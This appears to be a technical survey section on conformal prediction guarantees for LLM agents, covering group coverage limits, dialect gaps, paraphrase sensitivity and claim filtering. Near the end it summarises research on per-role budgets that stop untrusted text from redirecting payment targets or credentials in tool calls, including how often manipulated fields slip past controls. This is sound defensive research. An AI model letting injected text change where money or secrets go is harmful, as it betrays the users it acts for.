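The worst-case rule ignores everything outside the set. This is dangerous when a miss is very expensive. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate the largest expected loss that an action could have if the set covers the truth with probability 1 − α:

L_in + α · max(0, L_out − L_in),

where L_in is the action's worst loss inside the set and L_out its worst loss outside it. Their rule picks the action for which this figure is smallest.

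A set with one member is not always a good enough reason to act. Suppose the invoice assistant's set holds only the €480 invoice, with α = 10%. Asking costs €5 of the owner's time, and undoing a wrong payment costs €400. Under the worst-case rule, the loss is €0 for paying and €5 for asking, so the assistant pays. Under Wang and Dobriban's formula, paying could have an expected loss of €40, so the assistant asks. By that formula, it should pay without asking only if a wrong payment would cost less than €50.

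The formula assumes that the 10% miss rate applies to every request, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. If 40% of sets have one member and all the misses fall among those sets, a quarter of the payments the assistant makes without asking are wrong.

On the X-ray task, Wang and Dobriban initially found little difference between their method and that of Kiyani and colleagues. Their own method made fewer critical mistakes but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, Kiyani and colleagues' method did much worse as the permitted miss rate rose, while Wang and Dobriban's almost eliminated critical mistakes. The version with larger losses is probably more relevant to an agent that can delete files or send money.

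### When the choice of action affects coverage

The outcome often depends on which action an agent takes, so each action needs its own prediction set. A diagnosis is different, because the patient has the same disease whichever treatment the doctor picks. Zheng and Jin (2026) point out in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* that requiring 90% coverage for each action's set doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for the action that the agent chooses.

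Suppose the assistant can pay by five routes and has a set of possible arrival days for each. Each set misses the true day in 10% of cases, always because its days are too early, and no two sets miss in the same case. An assistant that picks the route with the earliest worst-case arrival will tend to choose the one whose set is wrong, because that set makes the route look faster than it is. If it does this whenever a set is wrong, the chosen set misses in 50% of cases, although each set has 90% coverage.

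Zheng and Jin require coverage only for the action that the worst-case rule selects. This is circular, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which set has to be right. They resolve it with a two-stage weighted conformal procedure. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, the procedure kept the promised coverage and achieved higher utility than existing methods. The theory assumes a finite list of actions, so it suits choosing between payment routes better than wording an email.

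## Reliability on average and reliability for one user

If an assistant carries out 100 tasks for each of 1,000 users and 95% of all the tasks succeed, every user may have seen five failures, or 50 users may have seen only failures and the other 950 none. A claim of 95% reliability is true in both cases because the figure is an average over all tasks, regardless of who asked for them.

Luck alone will also give some users more failures than others. If every task has the same independent 5% chance of failing, about six of the 1,000 users will see no failures, and about 28 will see ten or more. One unhappy user is therefore weak evidence that the assistant works badly for people like them.

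*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall and still wrong for every patient under 25.

### The lowest coverage a group can have

Let p be a group's share of all cases and α the overall miss rate. If the sets miss a fraction m of the group's cases, those misses make up p × m of all cases. This can't be more than α, so m is at most α/p, and

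coverage in the group ≥ 1 − α/p.

With 90% coverage overall, a group that makes up 20% of cases has at least 50% coverage, even if every miss falls in that group. If the group's share of cases is no larger than the overall miss rate α (here 10%), its coverage can be zero.

| Group's share of cases | Lowest coverage if the average is 90% | Lowest coverage if the average is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
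| 20% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary threshold can produce the worst case. Suppose 80% of payment requests give the supplier's full name, and the scores of the right payments are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The other 20% use a nickname such as "the printers", and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 90th percentile of all the scores is 0.5, and using it as the threshold gives 100% coverage for requests with a full name and 50% for requests with a nickname. An owner who always writes nicknames gets 50% coverage from a system with a true 90% guarantee.

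### Why no method can promise coverage for every prompt

No useful method can promise 90% coverage for every possible prompt without assumptions about the data, as Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives this result from older statistical theory. Its argument also covers finite lists of answers, so it applies to a mailbox with 50 payments.

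1. Choose a prompt so rare that it won't appear in the calibration set. In the real world, this prompt clearly refers to one payment.
2. Imagine a second world that differs only in what this prompt means. There, the right payment is equally likely to be any of the 50.
3. The calibration data look the same in both worlds because the prompt never appears in them. The method therefore produces the same sets for this prompt in both.
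4. In the second world, a set with k payments contains the right one with probability k/50. For 90% coverage, the sets must hold 45 payments on average.
5. They must then also hold 45 on average in the real world, where one payment would have been enough.

A method with this guarantee does no better on such a prompt than one that ignores the prompt and offers the whole mailbox 90% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. If the answer is a number with no upper limit, such as a delay, the interval's average length must be infinite.

 

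Tibshirani and colleagues treat a prediction set as the result of testing every candidate and keeping those the test doesn't reject. Coverage limits how often the test may reject the right answer, but the set is small only if the test rejects most wrong answers. A test can't detect a difference that doesn't affect the data, according to a theorem Charles Kraft published in 1955. So for the rare prompt, the test rejects a randomly chosen payment at most 10% of the time.

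Strictly, the theorem concerns prompts with probability zero. Any text that people might type has some small probability, but this makes little difference. If a prompt turns up once in 10,000 requests, a calibration set of 99 cases has less than a 1% chance of including it. By the same argument, the sets for that prompt must still contain at least 89% of the mailbox on average.

### Promising coverage for every large group

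Barber and colleagues therefore studied a weaker guarantee, which requires 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. Ordinary conformal prediction meets it when run at the stricter level 1 − αδ, where α is the miss rate allowed within each group. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, that level is 99.5%, so at most 0.5% of all cases are misses. Even if all the misses fall in one group with 5% of the cases, that group's miss rate is at most 0.5/5, or 10%.

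Raising coverage this way requires more calibration data and widens the intervals. A 99.5% threshold needs at least 199 calibration cases, so the firm with 99 can't use it. For a delay with normally distributed errors, the interval is 71% wider than at 90%. Protecting groups as small as 1% requires 99.9% coverage, which needs at least 999 cases and makes the interval twice as wide as at 90%.

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better while protecting every such group under every distribution. Protecting every group is hard because a group can be any collection of cases. Suppose a method misses 1% of all cases. A group containing those misses and enough successes to make up 5% of all cases would have a 20% miss rate. A group has to be defined by facts known beforehand, such as the prompt, but when every prompt is different, we can't rule out from the data that some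 pattern in the prompts picks out exactly these cases.

The precise bound also allows a method to occasionally return an empty set at random, which uses up some of the permitted misses, but this has no benefit when errors are normally distributed.

### What the theorems leave open

These results limit only what we can guarantee about a method. An assistant may have 90% coverage for every user, but we cannot prove it from calibration data without further assumptions.

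The theorems do not rule out guarantees for groups chosen in advance, if each group has enough calibration cases. For example, a firm can calibrate separately for requests with full names and requests with nicknames, because it sees plenty of both.

Coverage is harder to guarantee for groups of similar cases. Many systems represent a prompt as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, in which similar prompts lie close together. A firm might want 90% coverage within every sphere around a prompt that holds at least 5% of requests. Barber and colleagues measure the flexibility of such a family of groups by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For spheres, this is one more than the number of coordinates in the embedding. With 1,000 coordinates and 499 or fewer past cases, a slightly stronger version of the firm's coverage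 promise is as hard to meet as a promise to protect every group.

Their positive result requires the family of groups to have a VC dimension well below δn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 5%, this is only about 6. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but simple families of groups clearly meet the condition more easily.

Assumptions about the data can also help. If a delay is a linear function of the recorded facts plus normally distributed noise of constant size, the textbook interval has exactly the stated coverage for every combination of facts. Tibshirani and colleagues use this example to show that the impossibility comes from allowing every distribution. A weaker assumption, *smoothness*, is that similar cases have similar distributions of outcomes. Under this assumption, coverage for each case approaches the target as the data grow.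 Smoothness rules out the imaginary second world, where one prompt behaves unlike all its neighbours. Whether it holds for agents has to be tested, and experiments with reworded instructions give reason for doubt.

### Success rates by dialect and age

The theorems allow large differences between users, and Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured some in *Lost in Simulation*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service requests, such as returning an order. The agent succeeds only if the shop's database ends up in the correct state and the customer receives all the required information.

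The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each received written instructions for four of 18 shopping tasks and chatted with the agent to complete them. Most groups had about 40 participants. The table gives the success rates for the American groups.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
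| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall American success rate was 45.2%, which is a poor estimate for either group. The difference between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The 19-point gap among the oldest participants is less certain because that group had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

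The study can't fully separate dialect from other differences, because the researchers recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, based on what participants reported about themselves. Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant. The study tested only one agent, and newer agents may have a smaller gap.

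The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone. A user might have left out part of the instructions, for example. If a guarantee covers only what the user typed, an agent can meet it by correctly following an incomplete request, even though the user doesn't get what they wanted. A group whose requests the agent often misunderstands may need a different remedy from a group that often leaves out details.

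### Simulated users

Developers usually test such agents with a second LLM playing the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that the choice of this LLM affects the agent's measured success rate. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then compared simulated and real users at six levels of task difficulty. The average gap in success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of each gap is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their results in five simulated runs. If the agent failed a task in all five runs partly through bad luck, it would tend to do better on that task afterwards with any user.

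This doesn't explain the difference in overall success. The 18 tasks averaged 50% success with simulated users because the researchers chose three from each success level between 0% and 100%. That average nearly matches the rate for speakers of Standard American English but is 11 points too high for the other group.

The simulated customers also used polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you" more often, in about 39% of their messages compared with 20% of messages from people. If a firm calibrates on simulated customers, the resulting guarantee holds only for them, and it can be off by different amounts for different groups of real customers.

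### One instruction in different words

Reliability may differ between users partly because they word their requests differently. Wording is easier to study because a researcher can change it while keeping the task fixed. Li and colleagues, who measured the feedback loop in simulated robot arms, also tested the effect of rewording the robot's instructions.

The main test used OpenVLA, a robot model that its developers had fine-tuned on ten tasks with one fixed sentence for each. It succeeded in 85.6% of 250 trials with those sentences, but its success rate fell 38 points, to 47.6%, with paraphrases. Replacing single words lowered the rate by 15 points, typing errors and odd capitals by 29, and changes to the sentence structure by 48.

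One LLM wrote the paraphrases and another checked them. One of the researchers later judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases had changed the task. The losses on the rest stayed within the original margins of error, so faulty paraphrases don't explain the result.

For this model, sentences with the same meaning led to very different success rates, which is a problem for any guarantee that assumes sentences with similar meanings have similar success rates. People also tend to have habits of phrasing, so a user whose habits differ from the training sentences could consistently get the lower rate.

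Asking the model several times didn't solve the problem. When the robot considered three paraphrases at each step and chose the most central of the proposed movements, it succeeded in 53.2% of trials. The paraphrases led to many of the same errors, which choosing among the movements couldn't remove.

The researchers did solve the problem by training the model further on the same demonstrations, with 210 different phrasings in place of the original ten sentences. This took about an hour. Success with paraphrases rose to 83.6%, two points above the same model's rate with the original sentences. A control model with the same amount of extra training on the original sentences still lost 32 points with paraphrases. The improvement carried over to phrasings the researchers had kept out of training.

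A robot can also become insensitive to wording by ignoring the instruction. To check for this, the researchers gave the model the instruction for a different task. It then completed the original task in only 2.8% of trials, so it was still following instructions. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, picked the right bowl 74% of the time with the wrong instruction, because the scene often showed which bowl was right. Good results with paraphrases in that test would therefore be weak evidence that a model follows instructions.

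Two stronger models lost only 10 and 7 points to paraphrases on tasks where the instruction was essential, and no measurable amount on other tasks. All of these results come from simulation with LLM-written English. Still, the remedy improved the model itself for the users it had served badly. No change of threshold could have done that, and a stricter one would only have given those users more alarms or larger sets.

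### The same request twice

Even one user with one fixed prompt may get different results on different days. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. They measure this with *outcome consistency*. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's score is

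(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed.

Two agents with the same average success can be completely different by this measure:

| | Agent A: always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | Agent B: succeeds 60% of the time on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
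| Chance that a random task succeeds five times in a row | 60% | 8% |
| Chance that a random task fails twice in a row | 40% | 16% |

Retrying a task with agent B makes sense if the failure did no damage. Retrying is useless with agent A, but a firm can find out which tasks fail and stop offering them. Agent A has a perfect consistency score, yet its failures are as concentrated as possible, so a user who needs only the failing tasks never gets a success. High consistency therefore helps a user only if the agent also has high success rates on the tasks that user needs.

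Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had checked. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. With five runs, chance raises the score (Agent B would average 0.23 instead of 0.04), so low measured scores understate the inconsistency.

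The variation is surprising because the researchers turned off random sampling wherever they could. Small differences remained in how servers carry out the calculations, and the reasoning models kept their default settings. Agents in ordinary use may vary more.

The researchers also reworded each task five times, adding abbreviations and typing errors like those of real users. This had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that having few possible actions protects an agent from small misunderstandings, whereas on open-ended tasks it may start a different search and drift further away. If so, a developer can't assume that an agent that tolerates rewording in one job will tolerate it in another.

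### The cases people ask about

Users also don't choose at random which results to question. The psychology paper *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (Huang, Xie and Chen, 2021) reports that bad outcomes prompt thoughts about what might have been more often than good ones do. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that people without technical training mostly ask an AI system for an explanation when its behaviour surprises them.

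This matters for the method that predicts what a different prompt would have led to. Suppose 10% of a network operator's episodes are disappointing. The prediction sets contain a good match for the true counterfactual report in 93% of ordinary episodes and 63% of disappointing ones, so average coverage is 90%. The operator asks "what if" about half of the disappointing episodes and 2% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 episodes, the operator therefore asks about 50 disappointing and 18 ordinary ones, and coverage among these 68 is 71%.

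The guarantee would even allow the sets to miss in all 68 episodes, because these make up only 6.8% of the total, less than the permitted miss rate of 10%.

People's edits may be unusual too. According to Huang and colleagues, whether an outcome was good or bad mainly affects whether people imagine an alternative, while how exceptional the events were mainly affects which alternative they imagine. An operator who tried an unfamiliar setting and got a poor result will probably ask about the familiar one. GPT-4's edits for the network experiment had no such pattern, so both the episodes and the new prompts could differ from the calibration cases.

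### Coverage for selected cases

Agents also select cases. The invoice assistant pays without asking when its prediction set has one member, and the owner cares most about coverage in those cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives an example from drug discovery, where researchers follow up only the compounds that look promising. In one real dataset, sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong more than 30% of the time, although the permitted miss rate was 1%. This is compatible with the guarantee, by the formula for groups, if such sets made up no more than about 3% of the total.

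They call the stronger requirement *selection-conditional coverage*:

P(the set contains the right answer | the case was selected) ≥ 1 − α.

Ordinary calibration doesn't provide this because the new case was selected, and most of the calibration cases might not have been. Jin and Ren's method, JOMI, restores a fair comparison as follows.

1. Take one calibration case and swap it with the new case.
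2. Apply the selection rule again. If it would now select the calibration case, keep that case.
3. Repeat this for every calibration case. The ones that remain form the *reference set*.
4. Compute the conformal threshold from the scores in the reference set alone.

If the rule uses the calibration cases' correct answers, the swap also requires an answer for the new case, so JOMI repeats the procedure for each possible answer. The method works for any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases.

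If 40 of the firm's 99 cases are in the reference set, a 90% target puts the threshold at their 37th smallest score. The new set of payments may then contain two where the old one had one. If the assistant pays only when the new set has one member, it has made a second selection, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Selection-conditional coverage differs from control of the *false coverage rate*, which is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the correct answer. With only one new case, that share counts as zero whenever the rule doesn't select the case. If an assistant pays without asking 10% of the time and is wrong every time it does so, its false coverage rate is 10%, but its selection-conditional coverage is zero.

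Selection becomes more complicated when cases arrive one at a time and earlier decisions affect later ones. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) tests this on predictions of drug properties, with a coverage target of 60%. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on the selected cases stayed well below the target. The paper's method, which compares the actual order of the data with other possible orders, always gave informative sets once about 40 labelled cases were available, while an older method was far more cautious.

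Jin and Ren's procedure requires a selection rule that a program can rerun on the calibration cases, and a user's decision to ask "what if" can't be rerun that way. The firm could instead calibrate only on episodes that users asked about, as long as people keep asking for similar reasons. It would still need the true counterfactual report for each episode.

An emulator can supply those reports, and an engineer could imitate the users by keeping only the disappointing episodes. If one episode in ten disappoints, the engineer would have to run about 290 episodes to collect the 29 that the test needs at a 10% target.

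## Guarantees for groups of users and kinds of action

A firm can promise 90% coverage for each group chosen in advance, even if it can't promise that for every prompt. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, a method Vladimir Vovk and colleagues named *Mondrian* conformal prediction in 2003.

At the invoice firm, a shared threshold of 0.5 covered all requests that gave a supplier's full name but only half of those that used a nickname, which made up 20% of requests. Calibrating the two groups separately gives thresholds of 0.45 for full names and 0.90 for nicknames, with 90% coverage in each group. An owner who writes nicknames now gets longer sets, and so more questions, but fewer wrong payments.

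Separate thresholds also help when the mix of requests changes. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a shared threshold is too low if the calibration data contain too many cases from a group with low scores. If nicknames rose from 20% to 50% of requests, the shared threshold would cover only 75% of all requests. With separate thresholds, coverage would stay at 90% if requests within each group were as difficult as before.

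### The smallest risk a group can certify

Suppose a group has n calibration cases. By the rank argument behind split conformal prediction, the new case's score exceeds all of theirs with probability 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. Even if the firm uses the largest calibration score as its threshold, it will therefore miss the right answer with that probability. To promise a miss rate of α, it needs

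1/(n + 1) ≤ α, or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Guaranteeing a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 calibration cases. Conformal risk control has the same minimum for losses between 0 and 1, because it adds one worst-case loss to the calibration total.

Each group needs its own 99 cases. If the firm collects past requests at random, the total depends on the size of the group:

| Group's share of requests | Requests needed for 90% coverage | Requests needed for 99% coverage |
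|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 198 |
| 20% | 45 | 495 |
| 5% | 180 | 1,980 |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 |

These are averages, since a random sample may contain fewer cases from the group than expected. Each threshold uses only its own group's cases, so the bookkeeper can save work by labelling just some of the common requests.

A group with only slightly more cases than the minimum still has an unreliable threshold. The firm's original 99 cases would include about 20 with nicknames. With 20 cases, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 19th smallest score, and long-run coverage for cases with nicknames has a 7% chance of being below 80%.

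### Overlapping groups

Mondrian calibration puts every case in exactly one group. But a single request may use a nickname, concern a foreign supplier and come from a new employee, which places it in three groups at once. Each combination of traits would then have to be its own group. Ten such yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, and guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% for each would require more than 100,000 calibration cases.

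Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid splitting the data this way. They start from a weighted average:

E[f(X) · (C − (1 − α))] = 0.

Here C is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and f gives each case a weight based on facts known beforehand. If the equation holds for every f, coverage is 1 − α for every prompt, which is the impossible guarantee. If it holds only when all cases have the same weight, the guarantee covers only the ordinary average. The operator can choose a class of weight functions between these two extremes.

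With two groups, let a be the weight for full names and b the weight for nicknames, and let c₁ and c₂ be the coverage in each group. For a 90% target, the equation becomes

a · 0.8 · (c₁ − 0.9) + b · 0.2 · (c₂ − 0.9) = 0.

With the shared threshold, coverage is c₁ = 100% in the first group and c₂ = 50% in the second. When a = b = 1, the terms are 0.08 and −0.08, so they cancel and the equation holds. When a = 0 and b = 1, only −0.08 remains and the equation fails. The equation holds for all values of a and b only if both groups have exactly 90% coverage.

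To achieve this, the method gives each case its own threshold. For nicknames and foreign suppliers, which can overlap, the threshold could be

q(x) = β₀ + β₁ · (1 if nickname) + β₂ · (1 if foreign supplier).

The program finds the three numbers by *quantile regression*. For a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 for every unit by which a score is above its threshold and 0.1 for every unit by which it is below. Raising β₁ slightly lowers the total penalty by 0.9 per unit of increase for each nickname request above its threshold and adds 0.1 for each one below. The total is lowest when about nine times as many nickname requests are below as above, which is 90% coverage for nicknames. The same reasoning applies to β₂ and foreign suppliers.

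This calculation has to include the new case. For each candidate payment, the program adds the candidate's score to the calibration data, refits the thresholds and keeps the candidate if its score is within the new threshold. A faster algorithm gives the same result. In simulations, ordinary quantile regression without this step fell noticeably short of its target when the number of features was 5% to 10% of the number of cases.

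For every group G in the chosen collection, Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α. If the scores have no ties, it is at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)).

With ten groups, 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, a group with a 20% share has between 90% and 95% coverage. For a group with a 5% share, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula doesn't rule out sets that contain every candidate answer. A randomized version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage. But an operator can't add features indefinitely, because once the regression has more parameters than calibration cases, it fits every score perfectly and the set includes every candidate answer.

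### Removing claims from an answer

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applies this approach to LLM text. The method splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and removes those that score below a threshold. The threshold depends on features of the prompt and the answer.

In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. A biography counted as a success if at most three false claims remained after filtering. When the filter used a single threshold, success rates varied with the number of views a person's page had. Adjusting the threshold for page views brought success rates close to the target in every group. The adjusted filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

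The filter removed many more claims on medical questions, where the guarantee was a 90% chance that an answer contained no unsupported claims. It kept an average of 24% of claims with an existing confidence score and 39% with one that Cherian and colleagues had improved for this use. It removed nearly all the text of one answer about the shingles vaccine.

They therefore also offer a weaker promise that varies by prompt. The method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and gives the probability that the remaining text has no unsupported claims. In tests, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were close to the actual success rates. A patient can read almost the whole vaccine answer this way, but has to decide how much to rely on it when the probability that it has no unsupported claims is 63%. LLMs also labeled the claims in both tests by comparing them with reference texts, so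 the guarantee covers what those LLMs accepted as supported.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, return to separate calibration for each group. Three LLMs estimate the probability that each claim is true, and their method, MACI, combines the estimates. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities until the product falls below the group's threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.52. A threshold of 0.80 keeps three claims. (Multiplying confidences is safe here because the product is only a score and calibration decides how high it has to be.)

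The table shows results on medical questions with an 80% target. The groups are based on the estimated risk of false claims.

| | One threshold | Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, low risk | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Coverage, medium risk | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Coverage, high risk | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Claims kept, all questions | 6% | 56% | 71% |

MACI's coverage is almost the same in all three groups. It also keeps the most claims, partly because combining three models gives better confidence scores. But it still keeps fewer claims when the target is stricter, with 50% kept at a 90% target and 30% at 95%. On biographies, it kept only 13% at 95%.

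The guarantee for each group also fails if questions within the group become harder. When Noh and colleagues calibrated on easier questions and tested on harder ones, coverage fell to 68%, 65% and 77% in the three groups, against a target of 80%. Adjusting the calibration data to resemble the test questions changed these figures to 76%, 84% and 75%.

### Thresholds that follow difficulty

An agent that draws several candidate answers can use more of them on hard prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) does this with Conditional Factuality Control. A second model scores each answer, and the acceptance threshold depends on an estimate of the prompt's difficulty. For calibration, each past prompt contributes the best score among its correct answers. Quantile regression then fits the threshold, following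 Gibbs and colleagues.

Llama 3 8B generated five answers to each school maths problem, and the problem's difficulty was the average of their scores. The coverage target was 95%.

| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
| Conditional thresholds, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.4 |
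| Conditional thresholds, full sets with a safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.6 |
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.0 |

The conditional thresholds improve coverage on the hardest problems, but coverage for the worst group is still well below 95%. The theorem covers weighted averages over smooth functions of difficulty, not each of these five groups, and chance also pulls down the lowest of five measured rates. The last row is a bigger problem for the method, because taking the top-ranked answer did almost as well for the worst group and gave the user one answer instead of several to choose from.

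Shortening the sets can also reduce coverage, because this version drops answers that the threshold accepted. On trivia questions with an 80% target, the shortened sets covered 76.2%, while the full sets covered 80.1%.

### Features nobody chose

All these methods protect only the groups or features they are given. In Ye and colleagues' trivia experiment, with a 70% target and full sets, overall coverage was about 70% whichever features they used. Coverage in the worse-covered of two groups was 69% with their preferred features, but 57% and 53% with two alternatives. The preferred features were also used to define the two groups, so this result doesn't show how well those features would protect other groups.

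In Noh and colleagues' comparison, Cherian and colleagues' method, with a target of 80%, covered 76% of medical questions asking for information, 84% of those asking for an interpretation and 85% of those asking what to do. Its features, such as the length of the prompt, apparently did not separate these types of question well.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the same objection to the method of Gibbs and colleagues, that the operator has to know in advance which shifts to expect and usually doesn't. For example, a shop that grouped its requests by type of order would miss the dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found in customer service. To calibrate by dialect, the shop would have to know each customer's dialect or guess it from their messages.

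### Separate budgets for the parts of an action

The same reasoning applies to the different parts of a single action. When the invoice assistant sends an email, it fills in a recipient and a message. Text from a supplier's invoice can legitimately affect the message, but it should not change where money or private documents go.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) assigns each field of a tool call a role. "Target" covers recipients and payment accounts, "credential" covers passwords and similar secrets, and "content" covers message text. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text has influenced a field. A field counts as a *violation* if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent and the control let the field through.

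The limit for groups of users also holds for roles, because a role's violations can't outnumber all violations. If a role makes up a share p of all fields, its violation rate is at most the overall violation rate divided by p.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, targets made up about 12% of fields, so an overall limit of 1% permits a violation rate of up to about 8% (1%/0.12) for targets. To guarantee 1% for targets through the overall rate alone, the operator would have to lower the overall limit to 0.12%, which would restrict message text as severely as payment accounts.

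The measured rates show the same problem. An agent running on GPT-4o had violations in 10.5% of target fields under an overall limit of 10%. In a test with GPT-4o mini on another benchmark, the control let through every manipulated target field, even though the overall rate was only 2.9%.

Rahman and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control to each role separately, with a loss of 1 for each violation. The six models each had between 145 and 531 target fields for calibration, enough for a 1% budget. In testing, violation rates for targets were between 0% and 0.3%.

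Credentials were too rare for this. The number of calibration cases ranged from 0 to 22, depending on the model and the random split of the data. The average floor ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some splits for Qwen2.5-7B had no credential fields, so their floor was 100%. Even the roughly 91 credential fields from all six models combined would support only about a 3% limit at 95% confidence. A 1% limit would require about 300 credential fields.

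The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. This brought the floor below 0.5% for every model, and they observed no credential violations. But the guarantee covers only the pool's average violation rate. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit on the pool would permit a 20% violation rate for credentials.

### What the separate budgets cost

Strict budgets stop a lot of legitimate work. The table gives averages over the six models, with an overall limit of 10%. The "fixed threshold" is a simplified version of an earlier security system.

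| Control | Manipulated episodes with a high-risk violation | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged fields revert to a trusted value | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate budget for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

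The low completion rate in the last row follows partly from the small calibration sets. With a 1% budget, conformal risk control allows no violations in calibration with 145 fields and four with 531. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to stop nearly every manipulated field. The detector can't do this without also stopping many harmless ones, because it scores a manipulated target field above a harmless one only 71% of the time.

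Separating the roles seems to matter more than the conformal calculation. Rahman and colleagues tested thresholds under eight new conditions without recalibrating. Simple fixed thresholds for each role and conformal thresholds both stayed within a 2% budget in all eight. When they recalibrated both for the new conditions, the conformal thresholds met the budget in 97.5% of tests and the simple ones in 89.4%.

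The violation rate also depends on how common manipulation is. In the experiments, between 85% and 94% of the target fields were manipulated. If only 0.5% of a firm's target fields were manipulated, the firm could meet a 1% limit on violations by letting everything through. Calibrating only on manipulated fields solves this, but a 1% guarantee then requires at least 99 manipulated fields.

The researchers state other limits. The guarantee covers only the values of fields, so it doesn't cover an agent that picks the wrong tool, leaves out an action, calls tools in the wrong order or leaks information through message text. Fields of the same role in one episode may be related, and if they are, the data contain less information than the number of fields suggests. The completion rates come from recorded runs, so they don't show how an agent would change its plan after a refusal.

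### Giving severe errors more weight

Even with a separate budget for recipients, a misdirected €3 fee counts the same as a misdirected payroll. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that developers sort failures into severity classes and that benchmarks report the worst outcomes as well as averages.

Conformal risk control can use a loss that reflects severity. Suppose a trivial error has a loss of 0.01 and a ruinous one a loss of 1. An agent that makes trivial errors in 5% of episodes has an average loss of 0.0005. One that makes ruinous errors in 1% of episodes has a lower error rate, but its average loss is 0.01, which is 20 times as high.

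A weighted average can still hide the difference between rare, serious errors and frequent, trivial ones. With these weights, a limit of 0.01 permits a ruinous error in 1% of episodes or a trivial error in every episode. Rahman and colleagues tried several weighted losses with a single threshold for all fields, aiming to keep the violation rate among targets at or below 1%. On some models the rate exceeded this limit, reaching 21.2% in the worst case, and on one model a weighted loss reduced task completion to 0.4%.

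Setting a budget for each severity class avoids such trade-offs, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. The figures in the table apply when the firm sees no errors of the given class in calibration.

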